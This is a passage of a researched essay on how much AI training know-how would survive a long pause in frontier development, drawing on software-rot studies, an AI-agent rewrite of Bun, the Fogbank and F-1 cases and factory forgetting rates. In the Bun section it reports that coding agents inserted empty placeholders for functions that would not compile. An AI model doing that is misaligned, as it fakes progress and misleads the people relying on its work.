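The total is 16 to 25 months. With documents alone, the public could follow a full recipe to about where the closed laboratories had privately been between November 2024 and August 2025. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the three figures come from different tests. Snowball was compared with models of its own size, which are weaker than the largest ones, so the true total could well be higher.

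Moonshot can represent the open-weight developers. It would have everything the public has, plus its own files on Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was about 3 months behind the closed laboratories if its unreleased work was as far ahead of its products as theirs was, and up to 10 months behind if it had no unreleased work. If part of its score came from distillation, its knowledge would be further behind than either figure suggests.

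A leading closed laboratory would be up to date by definition, but only with its own methods.

| | Public reader | Moonshot | Leading closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of newest complete recipe | 16–25 months | 3–10 months | Current |
| Best weights available | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro and any unreleased model | Its newest internal model |
| Training data | Public datasets, including those of Olmo 3 and Marin | Its own data, filters and mixture | Its own data, with feedback from users where it keeps it |
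| Large-scale running | Published accounts such as Meta's for Llama 3 | Logs of its own runs | Logs of some of the largest runs ever made |
| Post-training | Marin's record, and descriptions without the tasks | The tasks and environments behind K3.1 Pro | Its own tasks, graders and trial results |
| Failed experiments | The few that teams have published | Its own | Its own |

The entries for the two companies are accurate only if the companies keep their files and can find things in them. The entries also cover only what somebody wrote down or a computer logged. An engineer's sense of which loss spikes to ignore would be missing from all three columns.

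Public readers are better off than the first row alone suggests, because of the second row. Anyone satisfied with the abilities of a closed model from September 2026 could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of training a model. They could also ask it to help fill the gaps in the older recipes. A shortage of training knowledge would start to hinder people when they tried to build a model better than any they could download, which is what inspectors would most want to prevent.

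One leading laboratory's files could help such a person more than a year of published research. A government with its own frontier company could probably get the files by asking. Other governments would have to steal them, provided the laboratory had not destroyed or sealed them.

Moving the start of the pause back to 4 November would take only a month off the public reader's total, but a new release could change it much more. Marin was aiming to finish its 535-billion-parameter model by December, and a complete record of how to turn that model into a good agent would shorten the largest of the three lags, which is 9 to 15 months.

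A negotiated pause would also come with some warning. During the talks, a laboratory might publish its methods, write them up for its own later use, or stop releasing anything in case the talks failed.

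## Whether old training code would still run

A laboratory's training code contains fixes for many faults that its engineers may have forgotten, but later engineers benefit only if they can run it. Unchanged code stops working because people change the software and hardware around it, which programmers call software rot. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) traces the idea to a 1994 paper by the computer scientist David Parnas.

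### How one change breaks other layers

Konrad Hinsen, who develops scientific software, describes such software as a stack of four layers. *Reproducibility and Traceability* (2024), a set of NCEAS course notes, puts general-purpose operating systems at the bottom. In a 2017 post on Rogue Scholar, Hinsen compares developers to homeowners in an earthquake zone, because both build on foundations that may move. A large training run has more layers than most scientific software.

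| Layer | What it does | A change that could cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Defines the model and the settings for a run | Someone uses a setting that the framework no longer recognises |
| Training framework | Splits the model across processors and saves checkpoints | A new version cannot read old checkpoints |
| PyTorch or JAX | Carries out the mathematics on each processor | Developers remove a function or change a default |
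| Communication library | Combines results from many processors | A new version adds numbers in a different order |
| Compiler | Turns code into instructions for the processor | A new version rejects old code or rearranges the arithmetic |
| Driver | Lets the operating system control the processor | A new version drops support for old processors |
| Processor | Does the arithmetic | A new generation cannot run instructions compiled for the old one |
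| Network | Carries data between machines | Old settings make the new equipment slow or unreliable |

Running training code from 2026 on processors from 2035 could require changes to nearly every layer of software. The new processors would need a new driver and compiler. The old copy of PyTorch would contain no instructions for them, so a team would have to install a newer version, which might lack a function that the training framework uses. Updating the framework might then break the model code.

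At least the team would notice those failures. Code can also run and give wrong results. Many training runs store numbers in bf16, the 16-bit format, which can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. In that format 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Training involves adding up numbers from thousands of processors, and a new communication library might add them in a different order, which can change the rounding error. Engineers can make this error much smaller by adding in a 32-bit format, if they know the old software did so.

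Hugging Face advises teams to test even a "seemingly innocent library upgrade", because they may otherwise spend days tracing a drop in performance to an update that seemed unrelated.

### How much code needs upkeep

Hugging Face also compares the size of four training frameworks. Its figures for three of them come from a technical report on TorchTitan.

| Framework | Core lines of code | Total lines | Use so far | Difficulty of changing it |
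|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 93,000 | 269,000 | Kimi K2, NVIDIA's Nemotron | Hard for beginners |
| DeepSpeed | 94,000 | 194,000 | BLOOM, GLM | Hard for beginners |
| Nanotron | 15,000 | 66,000 | StarCoder, SmolLM | Moderate |
| TorchTitan | 7,000 | 9,000 | Tests by the PyTorch team | Moderate |

Newcomers could read all of TorchTitan in a few weeks, whereas Megatron-LM is 30 times as long. But TorchTitan is short partly because it leaves much of the splitting up of a model to PyTorch, so its users depend more on PyTorch staying the same. When Hugging Face made the comparison, TorchTitan's developers were still improving its support for mixture-of-experts models, the design that most of the largest open-weight models use.

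No single training run uses every line of a large framework, so a team could maintain only the parts it needed, though it would first have to work out which parts those were. Hugging Face, which wrote its own training framework, Nanotron, warns that building one takes a lot of expertise and debugging time.

### How often old research code still runs

There is little direct evidence on how quickly training frameworks rot, but researchers have tried to rerun thousands of smaller programs. One large study covered Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code with explanations and results. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 papers. Of these, 15,817 were in the language Python and came with a standard list of the other software they needed. An automatic program tried to install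 that software and run each notebook:

- The software installed successfully for 10,388 notebooks.
- 1,203 of those (12%) ran without an error.
- 879 (8%) also gave the same results as the original.

Missing software caused most of the errors, even though the listed software had installed. Another common cause was a missing data file, or a file path that worked only on the author's computer. When the software would not install, Samuel and Mietchen suspected that the listed packages needed other packages that had changed or disappeared. An earlier study of notebooks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had similar findings. According to *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*, 24% of those notebooks ran and 4% gave the original results.

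Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, tested programs in R, a language for statistics, from 2,109 collections in Harvard's Dataverse archive. They tried each file with three versions of R and counted it as a success if any version worked. Only 25% of files ran as supplied, and 40% ran after a simple program had corrected file paths and installed missing libraries. These rates leave out about half the files, which did not finish in the time allowed.

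Rot explains only part of these low rates. A notebook that doesn't list all the software it needs would have failed on someone else's computer the day it was published. Trisovic and colleagues found no clear difference between old and recent code, and in the biomedical study errors per notebook peaked for papers from 2021, only two years before the test. Training frameworks should do better than most research code because many teams use them and people are paid to test them.

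Lin and Zhang (2020) come closer to measuring rot alone, because they tested programs that had once worked. In 2015 the organisers of a challenge for search-engine researchers collected programs that anyone with the right documents could rerun with a single script. Four years later, Lin and Zhang found that most no longer reproduced their results in a modern computing environment.

People willing to repair old code do much better at getting it to run. ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* invited scientists to rerun the code behind papers they had published before 2010. The journal's editors expected most attempts to fail. Thirty-five researchers signed up with 43 papers, and by August 2020 they had written 28 reports. Of the 13 reports that had passed peer review, 11 described a success. Nicolas Rougier, one of the organisers, wrote in Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years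 From Now?* (2020) that most participants got their code to run, though "not without pain".

These were volunteers working on their own programs, and anyone who had lost the code had little reason to finish a report. After a long pause, newcomers would have to make the same repairs to other people's code, and they might do better to rewrite some of it. Hinsen and Rougier (2021), in *ReScience*, describe a brain model written in 6,000 lines of Delphi, an older language, with ambiguous documentation. Rougier and a doctoral student took three months to replace it with 200 lines of Python. Naur likewise recommended rewriting programs whose authors had gone. Nobody could shrink Megatron-LM that far, but a team that wanted to train one kind of model on one kind of processor could leave out much of it.

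### Meta's abandoned training code

Meta released metaseq, the code it used to train OPT-175B, in May 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company wanted to make it easier for other researchers to build on its work. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the last change to the code came in April 2024, and Meta has since archived the repository, so nobody can submit fixes. The repository still has 154 open issues, mostly bug reports, questions and requests.

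A working life of two years is short but not extraordinary. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) followed 27 repositories of tools that test how well models cope with unusual inputs. The estimated median time before a repository went 180 days without activity was about 3.4 years.

It is unclear whether metaseq, which is now archived, can still train a model. A team with the A100 processors that Meta used and copies of all the software from 2022 would have a good chance of running it. A team using processors from 2026 would probably have to update PyTorch and then repair metaseq to work with the new version. It would also need the parts of NVIDIA's Megatron software that Meta had used.

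The finished models are much easier to use. The Hugging Face page for a 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, the family that Zhang and colleagues trained, gives commands for running it with current software. The instructions for metaseq also explain how to run OPT models with an NVIDIA program and train them further with DeepSpeed. Several groups have reason to support a popular model, but few people need to repeat its training run. After a pause, newcomers might therefore be able to run old weights but not the code that produced them.

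### How a pause would affect rot

Software rots more slowly when fewer people change the layers around it. If the companies that design AI processors stopped making new generations, there would be fewer new drivers and compilers to break old code. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If each of the eight layers has a probability *p* of a breaking change in any year, independently of the others, the chance that nothing breaks in *n* years is

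(1 − *p*)^(8*n*).

With a *p* of 10%, code would have about a 1.5% chance of surviving a five-year pause unbroken. If a freeze cut *p* to 2%, the chance would be 45% over five years and 4% over 20. A break is not necessarily serious, because it may take only an hour to repair.

Some of the software and hardware that old training code depends on would probably keep changing during a pause. People use PyTorch for much more than frontier training, and operating systems need security updates. Processors also fail, and the replacements might be a different model. A company might shut down a download site that no longer had customers, and the maintainers would find other jobs. In the study of biomedical notebooks, 49 code repositories were missing in 2021, and all 49 were still missing two years later.

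Engineers could maintain the software by using it to train the smaller models that the agreement allowed, but they might not use the parts that a frontier run needs most. For example, Hugging Face's settings for a model with 1 billion parameters turn off two of the main ways to split a model across processors, because a model of that size fits on one. SmolLM3's parallelism bug was in the code for one of these methods. To keep that code working, engineers would have to split small models across as many processors as the agreement allowed, even when the models didn't need it.

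### Ways to preserve old software

The simplest precaution is to record the exact version of every program a run used. A laboratory can also store the programs together in a container, a package that runs in much the same way on different computers. A reviewer quoted in PeerJ's *Review History* thought that a list of versions could keep code usable for several years and a container for decades. The estimate for containers is a guess, since Docker, the most popular container software, dates only from 2013. A container also leaves out the driver, the software that controls the hardware, which stays on the host machine. The programs in an old container may also lack instructions for a new processor.

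ReScience recommends several public archives to people looking for old code. Software Heritage aims to collect all publicly available source code, and the operating system Debian has kept daily copies of its software packages since 2005. These archives would preserve most of an open framework, but not a laboratory's private code. Some essential software is proprietary, and its licence may forbid anyone else to distribute it. *Defending your code against dependency problems*, from the Software Sustainability Institute, gives the chemistry program DL_POLY as an example. Before the pause, while the supplier was still in business, a laboratory would need to get permission to keep such software in its archive.

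Storing old hardware avoids most of the problem. Rougier used a vintage Apple IIe to run a program he had written 32 years earlier. Thousands of spare processors would be expensive to store, though, and inspectors might reasonably object to them. A few machines would be much less of a worry. They could not train a frontier model, but engineers could run the old software on them and compare its results with those from new hardware.

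### Rewriting old code with AI agents

AI agents have made it practical to translate a large program into another language, so a team with no maintainers no longer has to choose between years of repairs and starting again. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, was moved from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's Claude did the work in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

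Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the new version is in real use. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already uses the Rust code. Willison (2026) supports this, having found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release in his own copy of Claude Code.

The method had several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and Claude wrote the conclusions down as a guide.
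2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.
4. Up to 64 agents at a time worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They then fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

At the same price per line, moving all of Megatron-LM would cost about $80,000. This is a rough estimate because code for thousands of processors is harder to test than Bun, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the cost of a frontier run. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, which lets people keep using existing models, both cheaters and people restarting lawfully could use those models to move the code. Software rot would then add less to the cost of relearning than the notebook studies suggest.

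However, Bun was an unusually good candidate. Its tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and on one platform they made nearly 1.4 million checks. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that researchers often skip tests and lists of required software to save time. Sumner had also written the original program, so he could tell when the agents were going wrong. At one point they started putting empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, and he had to change their instructions.

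### Faults that tests would miss

Although the new version of Bun passed every test, Sumner's team later found 19 faults that the old version did not have. In one, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests never reached the limit, but some users' projects did. A fault in a training framework could likewise stay hidden until someone ran it on thousands of processors.

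Rare faults are also hard to catch. Before its latest large run, Marin's team found a calculation that failed about once in 10,000 steps, and only in some runs. Even if a fault like that could occur in every run, a test of 100 steps would miss it 99% of the time. It would need about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

Training code would also be harder to test than Bun. Most of Bun's tests have one right answer, but a new version of a training framework may do the same sums in a different order, so its results will seldom match the old ones to the last digit. Engineers have to decide how large a difference to accept. If they accept errors of up to *ε* at each step, random errors will mostly cancel out and add up to about 100*ε* over 10,000 steps. A bug that always pushed the result in the same direction could add up to 10,000*ε* and still pass the same test. Real training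 does not simply add up its errors, so the damage could be smaller or larger.

The best protection is a record of what the old software did. The SwaFlow release, for example, includes full training states and the exact order of the data. Engineers could load one of those states into a new version of the framework, train for several thousand steps, and compare the loss with the original run's. They would also need to know how much the loss normally varies between runs, which the original team could measure by repeating that stretch a few times.

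Before a pause, a closed laboratory could make a similar set of reference results for its own framework, at little cost compared with a frontier run. Its successors could then use them to check any code an AI agent had rewritten. A government that had stolen only the code would not have these results, and might not discover a numerical fault until weeks into a secret run.

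## Manufacturing know-how lost although records survived

In the 2000s, engineers at an American weapons factory used old records to rebuild the production process for a material codenamed Fogbank. The product did not work, because the original process had depended on something its inventors had never noticed.

### How the United States stopped making Fogbank

Fogbank is a material used in several American hydrogen bombs, including the W76 warhead that submarines carry. Its composition and purpose are classified. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, experts have concluded from officials' public remarks that it is probably an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, and that it sits between the bomb's two stages.

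The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when it finished the last W76 warheads, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. In the early 1990s, before anyone planned to refurbish those warheads, officials decided to dismantle the production facility. They kept only a pilot plant with a few machines for making test quantities.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons complex, began a programme to keep the W76 in service for decades longer. This required new Fogbank, which had gone out of production only eleven years earlier. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired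 or left.

### The plan to relearn the process

NNSA saw the problem coming. It listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start, and planned to do three things:

1. Build a new facility early enough to leave two years for test runs.
2. Practise in the pilot plant while the new facility was under construction.
3. Develop an alternative material that was easier to make.

The new facility was supposed to start work in March 2005 but started about a year late. Y-12 had not opened a new manufacturing facility in 30 years and had lost practice at doing so, as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the disagreement.

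Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to other weapons. When work resumed in 2004, they learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. They still did less than NNSA had planned, so they missed chances to learn more before full production.

NNSA dropped the alternative material early because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had worked in nuclear tests. Computer simulations were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly like it. Yet in its review of another warhead programme, NNSA had warned against relying on past success, citing "we did it before so we can do it again" as an example of the mistake.

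In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, and it returned to the alternative material. The first refurbished warhead was still delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the alternative material
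- $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills

The Washington Examiner counts the $23 million twice, which would bring the total to $92 million. By GAO's figures, NNSA spent less recovering the Fogbank process than keeping Pantex ready while it waited. Neither figure includes the cost of building the new facility.

NNSA later announced that it had been making usable Fogbank since spring 2008, about two years after the new facility opened. It had originally expected test runs to take two years, so relearning took about as long as planned, and the warhead was late mainly because the facility opened late. An organisation that knows it has lost a skill may be able to estimate fairly well how long recovery will take, although this estimate could have been lucky.

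### The missing impurity

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76's nuclear parts, published an explanation, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to TWZ, most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so NNSA's staff reconstructed it from historical records. They also had to build a facility that met modern health and safety rules, and the Fogbank they produced was too pure.

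The fault developed in several steps:

1. The original makers purified an ingredient, but their method left some of a particular impurity behind.
2. The impurity slightly changed the structure of the material.
3. A later stage of production depended on that change, although nobody had documented it, tested for it or controlled it.
4. The modern method removed more of the impurity, so the later stage gave a worse product.

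Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored the level. The new team therefore understood Fogbank better than the original makers had.

The original scientists had seen similar failures. Perhaps the amount of impurity had varied and they had occasionally made a bad batch without knowing why. Even without an explanation, a record of those failures would have shown the new team that the process was less reliable than the instructions implied.

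The impurity differs from most of the missing knowledge in the laser and weapons laboratories because no one at Y-12 could have told a visitor about it. A visitor to a working laser could see how high the capacitor was, and a weapon designer could at least look at a scratched part and give an opinion. Retired Y-12 staff might have helped by accident if they had insisted on cleaning the ingredient the old way, but then nobody would have found out why it mattered.

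Even complete notes from the original makers would have had the same gap. To preserve the process without understanding it, NNSA would have had to keep the old equipment and the old source of the ingredient, or at least samples of the ingredient for later chemists to analyse.

### Why the warhead was late

NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it", in a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had to recreate a factory from nothing after the earlier decision to dismantle one, and that retirements made this harder. It called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

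Critics of the weapons complex blamed management for the delay. A newspaper had said the delay confirmed fears that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) replied that GAO had found bad management, which should not be mistaken for a loss of technical skill. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* likewise argues that Fogbank production had only needed some emphasis.

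| Explanation | What was missing | What it implies about the floor |
|---|---|---|
| GAO: few records, and the staff had gone | Knowledge that people could have written down | Low in this case, but better record-keeping would have raised it |
| NNSA: the recipe survived but the factory did not | Equipment, and people who had set it up before | High on paper, though even a good recipe takes time and money to use |
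| Critics: poor management | Time, steady funding and clear authority | High, because a well-run project would have recovered the process on schedule |
| Los Alamos: the process depended on an unknown impurity | Something nobody had ever known | Lower than the records suggest, by an amount that nobody can judge in advance |

These explanations are mostly compatible. GAO itself thought that better management might have prevented the delay, but the project had to manage the risk of relearning only because there was something to relearn. NNSA was right that it had not forgotten the role of the impurity, since it had never known about it. But its recipe gave an unusable product, so having the recipe does little to show that no knowledge was lost.

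Each party also had a reason to favour its own version. NNSA was answering an embarrassing audit. Nukewatch wanted to show that existing warheads could be maintained without the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that Congress later stopped funding. According to Nukewatch, others had used the Fogbank trouble to argue for that design. Outsiders cannot check how many records of the process survived, because the records are classified.

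Fogbank is good evidence that lost know-how can cause a delay of a year or more. Because NNSA recovered the process, the case offers little evidence that a determined government could lose such a technology for good. It fits the weakest-link model, in which one missing step can stop production. W76 refurbishment involved three design laboratories and four factories, and a single material delayed the first refurbished warhead.

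### Old requirements and old parts

The same audit covers a less famous case, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. NNSA planned to reuse a plastic part, but tests showed that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. The agency's attempt to develop a better plastic added $11 million to the cost, and the new plastic did not hold its shape.

The tests followed military requirements from the 1960s. NNSA later learned that the armed forces no longer used the bomb under the conditions that had caused the trouble. The military command responsible should have checked this requirement in 2001 or 2002, but took two more years to tell NNSA that it was unnecessary and another two to change it. The requirement had survived in writing, but no one promptly told NNSA whether it still mattered.

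Newcomers to AI training could waste effort in the same way. An old settings file might limit the length of the training text because processors then had little memory. A team that did not know the reason might keep the limit on much larger machines, or spend weeks trying to make new software apply it.

NNSA no longer made a plastic it needed to refurbish the B61 bomb, but it recovered enough from other versions of the bomb that it was dismantling. The military had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. A stock of finished parts can replace the ability to make them, at least until the stock runs out. Model weights are a better stock than plastic because people can copy them without limit. *Solar Open 2*, for example, took some of its starting parameters from an earlier model.

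### The Rocky Flats archive

Many more records survived of another weapons process, the making of pits, which are the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made about 1,000 pits a year during the Cold War. NNSA's *Plutonium Pit Production* dates the plant's closure to 1992.

The plant left behind hundreds of boxes, which sat in a vault at the Denver Federal Center. They contained data, reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations (Coggeshall, 2020, *Raiders of the lost archive*). An archivist would want much the same records from an AI laboratory, because notebooks and procedures show how people worked as well as what they made.

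The Department of Energy (2020) reported that a team was organising and digitising these boxes and others from closed plants, and had loaded some for secure transport to Los Alamos that August, 28 years after Rocky Flats closed. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *October 2021 Operational Highlights* (2021) records the arrival of another 254 boxes of production records from a federal records centre in Denver that had also shut down.

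Stored records can go missing in that time. The Justice Department lost track of more than 60 boxes from a criminal investigation into safety and environmental violations at Rocky Flats, Elliott reported for the Associated Press. The boxes held legal files rather than instructions for making pits, but the government had presumably meant to keep them too.

Los Alamos now uses the production records in its own pit work. The head of the laboratory's data division says in *The knowledge issue* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) that the Rocky Flats teams documented every process in detail, and that the documents help today's staff make better-informed decisions. Researchers have also searched the archive for evidence of how plutonium reacts with other materials. Such data could save years of waiting, because some reactions are slow and a 30-year test can't be repeated quickly.

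It is hard to say how much the archive has saved overall. The head of the data division has an obvious interest in showing that it is valuable, and he does not compare the results with what staff could have done without it. Los Alamos also had its own working plutonium specialists. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007), it was producing pits fit for the stockpile by 2007. That was well before the Denver boxes were moved.

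Making a few pits is also much easier than making 1,000 a year. NNSA states that after Rocky Flats closed, the country could no longer make new pits at the rate it needed. Staff can learn from documents how to weld a pit, but someone still has to build the production lines and train enough people to run them. An AI team that had kept training small models through a pause could be in a similar position, with the basic skills but no recent experience of using them at scale.

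Even thorough records can have gaps. Los Alamos scientists who predict how long old weapon parts will last need to know how those parts were made, because processing affects a material's properties. The original makers did not always record details that scientists now consider important. The scientists can often work out the missing information from the parts themselves, but only with techniques that they and their colleagues developed over decades.

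#### Searching the archive with AI

Surviving records can also be hard to search. Los Alamos has built a search tool called Terrier that covers more than two million documents, including some from Rocky Flats. The tool's manager estimates that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of the laboratory's documents.

The team first interviewed weapons experts and used their answers to map how important concepts relate. Software then had to turn typed and handwritten pages into digital text, but older programs often misread them, which led to errors in the index. In the past two years, the team has rescanned documents with better software and used language models to summarise them and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Staff can now ask Terrier a question in ordinary language, and it returns results from relevant documents.

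A tool like this gives newcomers more to start from without adding any documents, because it lets them use a larger share of the records. In the additive model, where each surviving choice counts separately, newcomers would start with 171 of the 200 choices instead of 144 if they could use 95% of the records rather than 80%. AI laboratories would have an easier job than Los Alamos, since almost all their records are already digital text.

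Terrier still depends on subject experts, who helped build its map of concepts and can check what the language models extract. If a laboratory waited until its experts had left, newcomers would have to judge for themselves whether the tool's answers were right. The same issue of the laboratory's magazine stresses mentoring, for lessons that staff cannot find in manuals or databases.

### The F-1 rocket engine

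Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The last Saturn V flew in 1973. The drawings survive, and so do several complete engines, although people often say that NASA lost the plans.

The drawings never fully described how to build the engine. Workers welded much of it by hand and adjusted parts to fit, and they did not record many of those adjustments on the drawings. Two engines of the same design could therefore differ in small ways that only their builders knew. Rand Simberg, an aerospace consultant and former manager at Rockwell, told the Washington Examiner that the Moon programme would be hard to repeat because most of the people who did it were very old or dead, and much of the work was "more art than science".

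In the early 2010s, a group of young NASA engineers took apart a stored F-1 engine and scanned its components to make a digital model. In January 2013 they fired an original gas generator, the part that drives the engine's fuel pumps. They learned details from the stored engine that the drawings lacked. They could see where a weld was, but not how the welder had kept the metal from warping.

Nobody has built a new F-1 engine from the drawings, so the case does not show whether anyone could. Engineers have had little reason to reproduce the original with every hand adjustment, because modern factories can make many of its parts in fewer pieces and with far less hand welding. A company that proposed an updated version planned to simplify the engine in this way.

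But redesigning the engine has its own risks. In the 1960s, early F-1s suffered from violent, uneven burning that could destroy an engine in a fraction of a second. Engineers had no theory good enough to predict it, so they tried many arrangements of the plate that sprays in the fuel, and set off small explosives inside running engines to see whether the burning would become steady again. Anyone who changed the final plate instead of copying it exactly might have to repeat some of those tests.

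NASA has described the general problem in a report on preserving knowledge from its programmes. Once a vehicle moves from development to flight, the agency gradually loses the theory and reasoning behind the vehicle's design and requirements, which makes later engineering worse and raises costs. Naur had observed the same thing in programmers who inherited a compiler. The F-1 case suggests that better drawings would have solved only part of the problem.

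### How quickly factories forget

These cases are memorable because something went wrong, so they may exaggerate how much manufacturers usually forget. Economists have tried to measure forgetting from ordinary production data. They start from the learning curve, which shows that a factory tends to need fewer hours of work per unit as it makes more units. If production slows and the hours per unit rise again, the factory may have lost some of the know-how it had gained.

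A simple version of the model is

*K*ₜ = *λK*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ.

*K*ₜ is the factory's stock of experience in month *t*, *q*ₜ is the number of units it makes that month, and *λ* is the share of the previous month's stock that it keeps. If *λ* is 1, the factory loses none of its experience. If production stops, the share left after a year is *λ*¹².

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They found that the yards lost about 25% of their accumulated experience each month. Thompson (2007) studied the same ships in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found a much slower loss of roughly 5% a month.

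Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied production of the Lockheed L-1011, a large passenger jet. After Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, it needed more hours to build each aircraft. Benkard estimated that the company kept about 61% of its experience over a year, or 96% a month.

| Study | Product | Kept after a month | Kept after a year | Kept after five years without production |
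|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 75% | 3% | Practically none |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | About 95% | 54% | 5% |
| Benkard | L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 9% |

The last column extends the monthly rates and is not a forecast for AI. The two estimates for Liberty ships differ by 20 percentage points a month because they use different data and methods. After a year, the lower rate would leave half of the experience and the higher rate almost none.

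The losses of experience in the table would also cause proportionally smaller losses in performance. Suppose hours per unit fall by 20% each time experience doubles, so that hours are proportional to *K*^(−0.32). A factory left with 9% of its experience would then need about 2.2 times as many hours for the next unit. That would be expensive, but the factory could still make the product.

There is a more basic reason not to read a floor off these figures. In the model, experience shrinks by the same percentage every month until nothing is left, so it rules out a floor from the start. A version with a floor *F*, measured as a share of the original experience, would be

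share left after *n* months = *F* + (1 − *F*)*λ*ⁿ.

A factory would keep 77% of its experience after a year with *F* at 40% and *λ* at 0.96, or with no floor and *λ* at 0.978. After 20 years, it would still have 40% in the first case and less than 1% in the second. Data from factories that slow down for a year or two cannot distinguish these cases, but the experience left after a pause of decades would depend almost entirely on which was right.

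#### Why firms with drawings still forgot

The shipyards and Lockheed had complete drawings and most of their tools throughout. Drawings specify the finished product, but a foreman can't learn from them which job to start first when a part arrives late, or which two crews will get in each other's way. Much of what workers learn in a factory is of this kind, and it is spread across hundreds of people.

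Layoffs break up work crews. Workers who stay may move to unfamiliar jobs, and those rehired later may not rejoin their old crew. Products also change. Lockheed introduced a new version of the L-1011, and experience with one version did not carry over completely to the other. In a statistical model, the effect of such a change can easily look like forgetting.

A factory can lose quality improvements even while it is working normally. Research on suppliers found that these gains erode over time. "The assumption that quality improvements are retained indefinitely is not correct", one of the researchers told the University of Illinois News Bureau. He advised firms to keep checking even when everything looked fine.

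AI training has less of this kind of knowledge to lose. Once an engineer has found a good order for the steps of a run, a script can repeat it, whereas a shipyard has to organise its crews again for each ship. The factory estimates probably apply best to work that teams still coordinate in person, such as dividing up processors or deciding whether to restart a run. Forgetting how to do this work would make resuming training after the pause slower and more wasteful, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

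### Impurities in data and hardware

Engineers can copy a training dataset exactly and check the copy with a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if even one character of the file does. Y-12's chemists had no way to copy an ingredient so precisely. If newcomers reuse the old data, code and hardware, they will also get any unnoticed "impurity" in them.

Newcomers may be unable or unwilling to reuse all of the old data. Copyright or privacy law might force a laboratory to delete some of it, much as modern safety rules required a new Fogbank facility. Newcomers might also collect fresh web pages to update a model, or run the old pages through a better filter. Each of these changes could remove something useful that nobody had identified.

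DeepSeek's R1 may be an example. Its base model's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, and these may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. DeepSeek denies that R1's success depended on them, and outsiders cannot easily test this without the original data. If it did, newcomers who followed the published recipe with a dataset cleaned to contain only human-written text would get worse results and might blame the algorithm.

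Formatting could matter in the same way. If a laboratory's old software left page titles and menus in the text, its model may have learned from them to tell different kinds of document apart. A newer program that extracted only the main text would look like an improvement, and a short trial might seem to confirm this because the model would predict the cleaner text more easily.

Hardware can also have unrecorded effects. Some processors treat extremely small numbers as zero to save time. A training recipe tuned on such a processor might become unstable on one that keeps those numbers, or vice versa. The engineers who wrote the recipe would have had no reason to mention this if all their machines behaved the same way.

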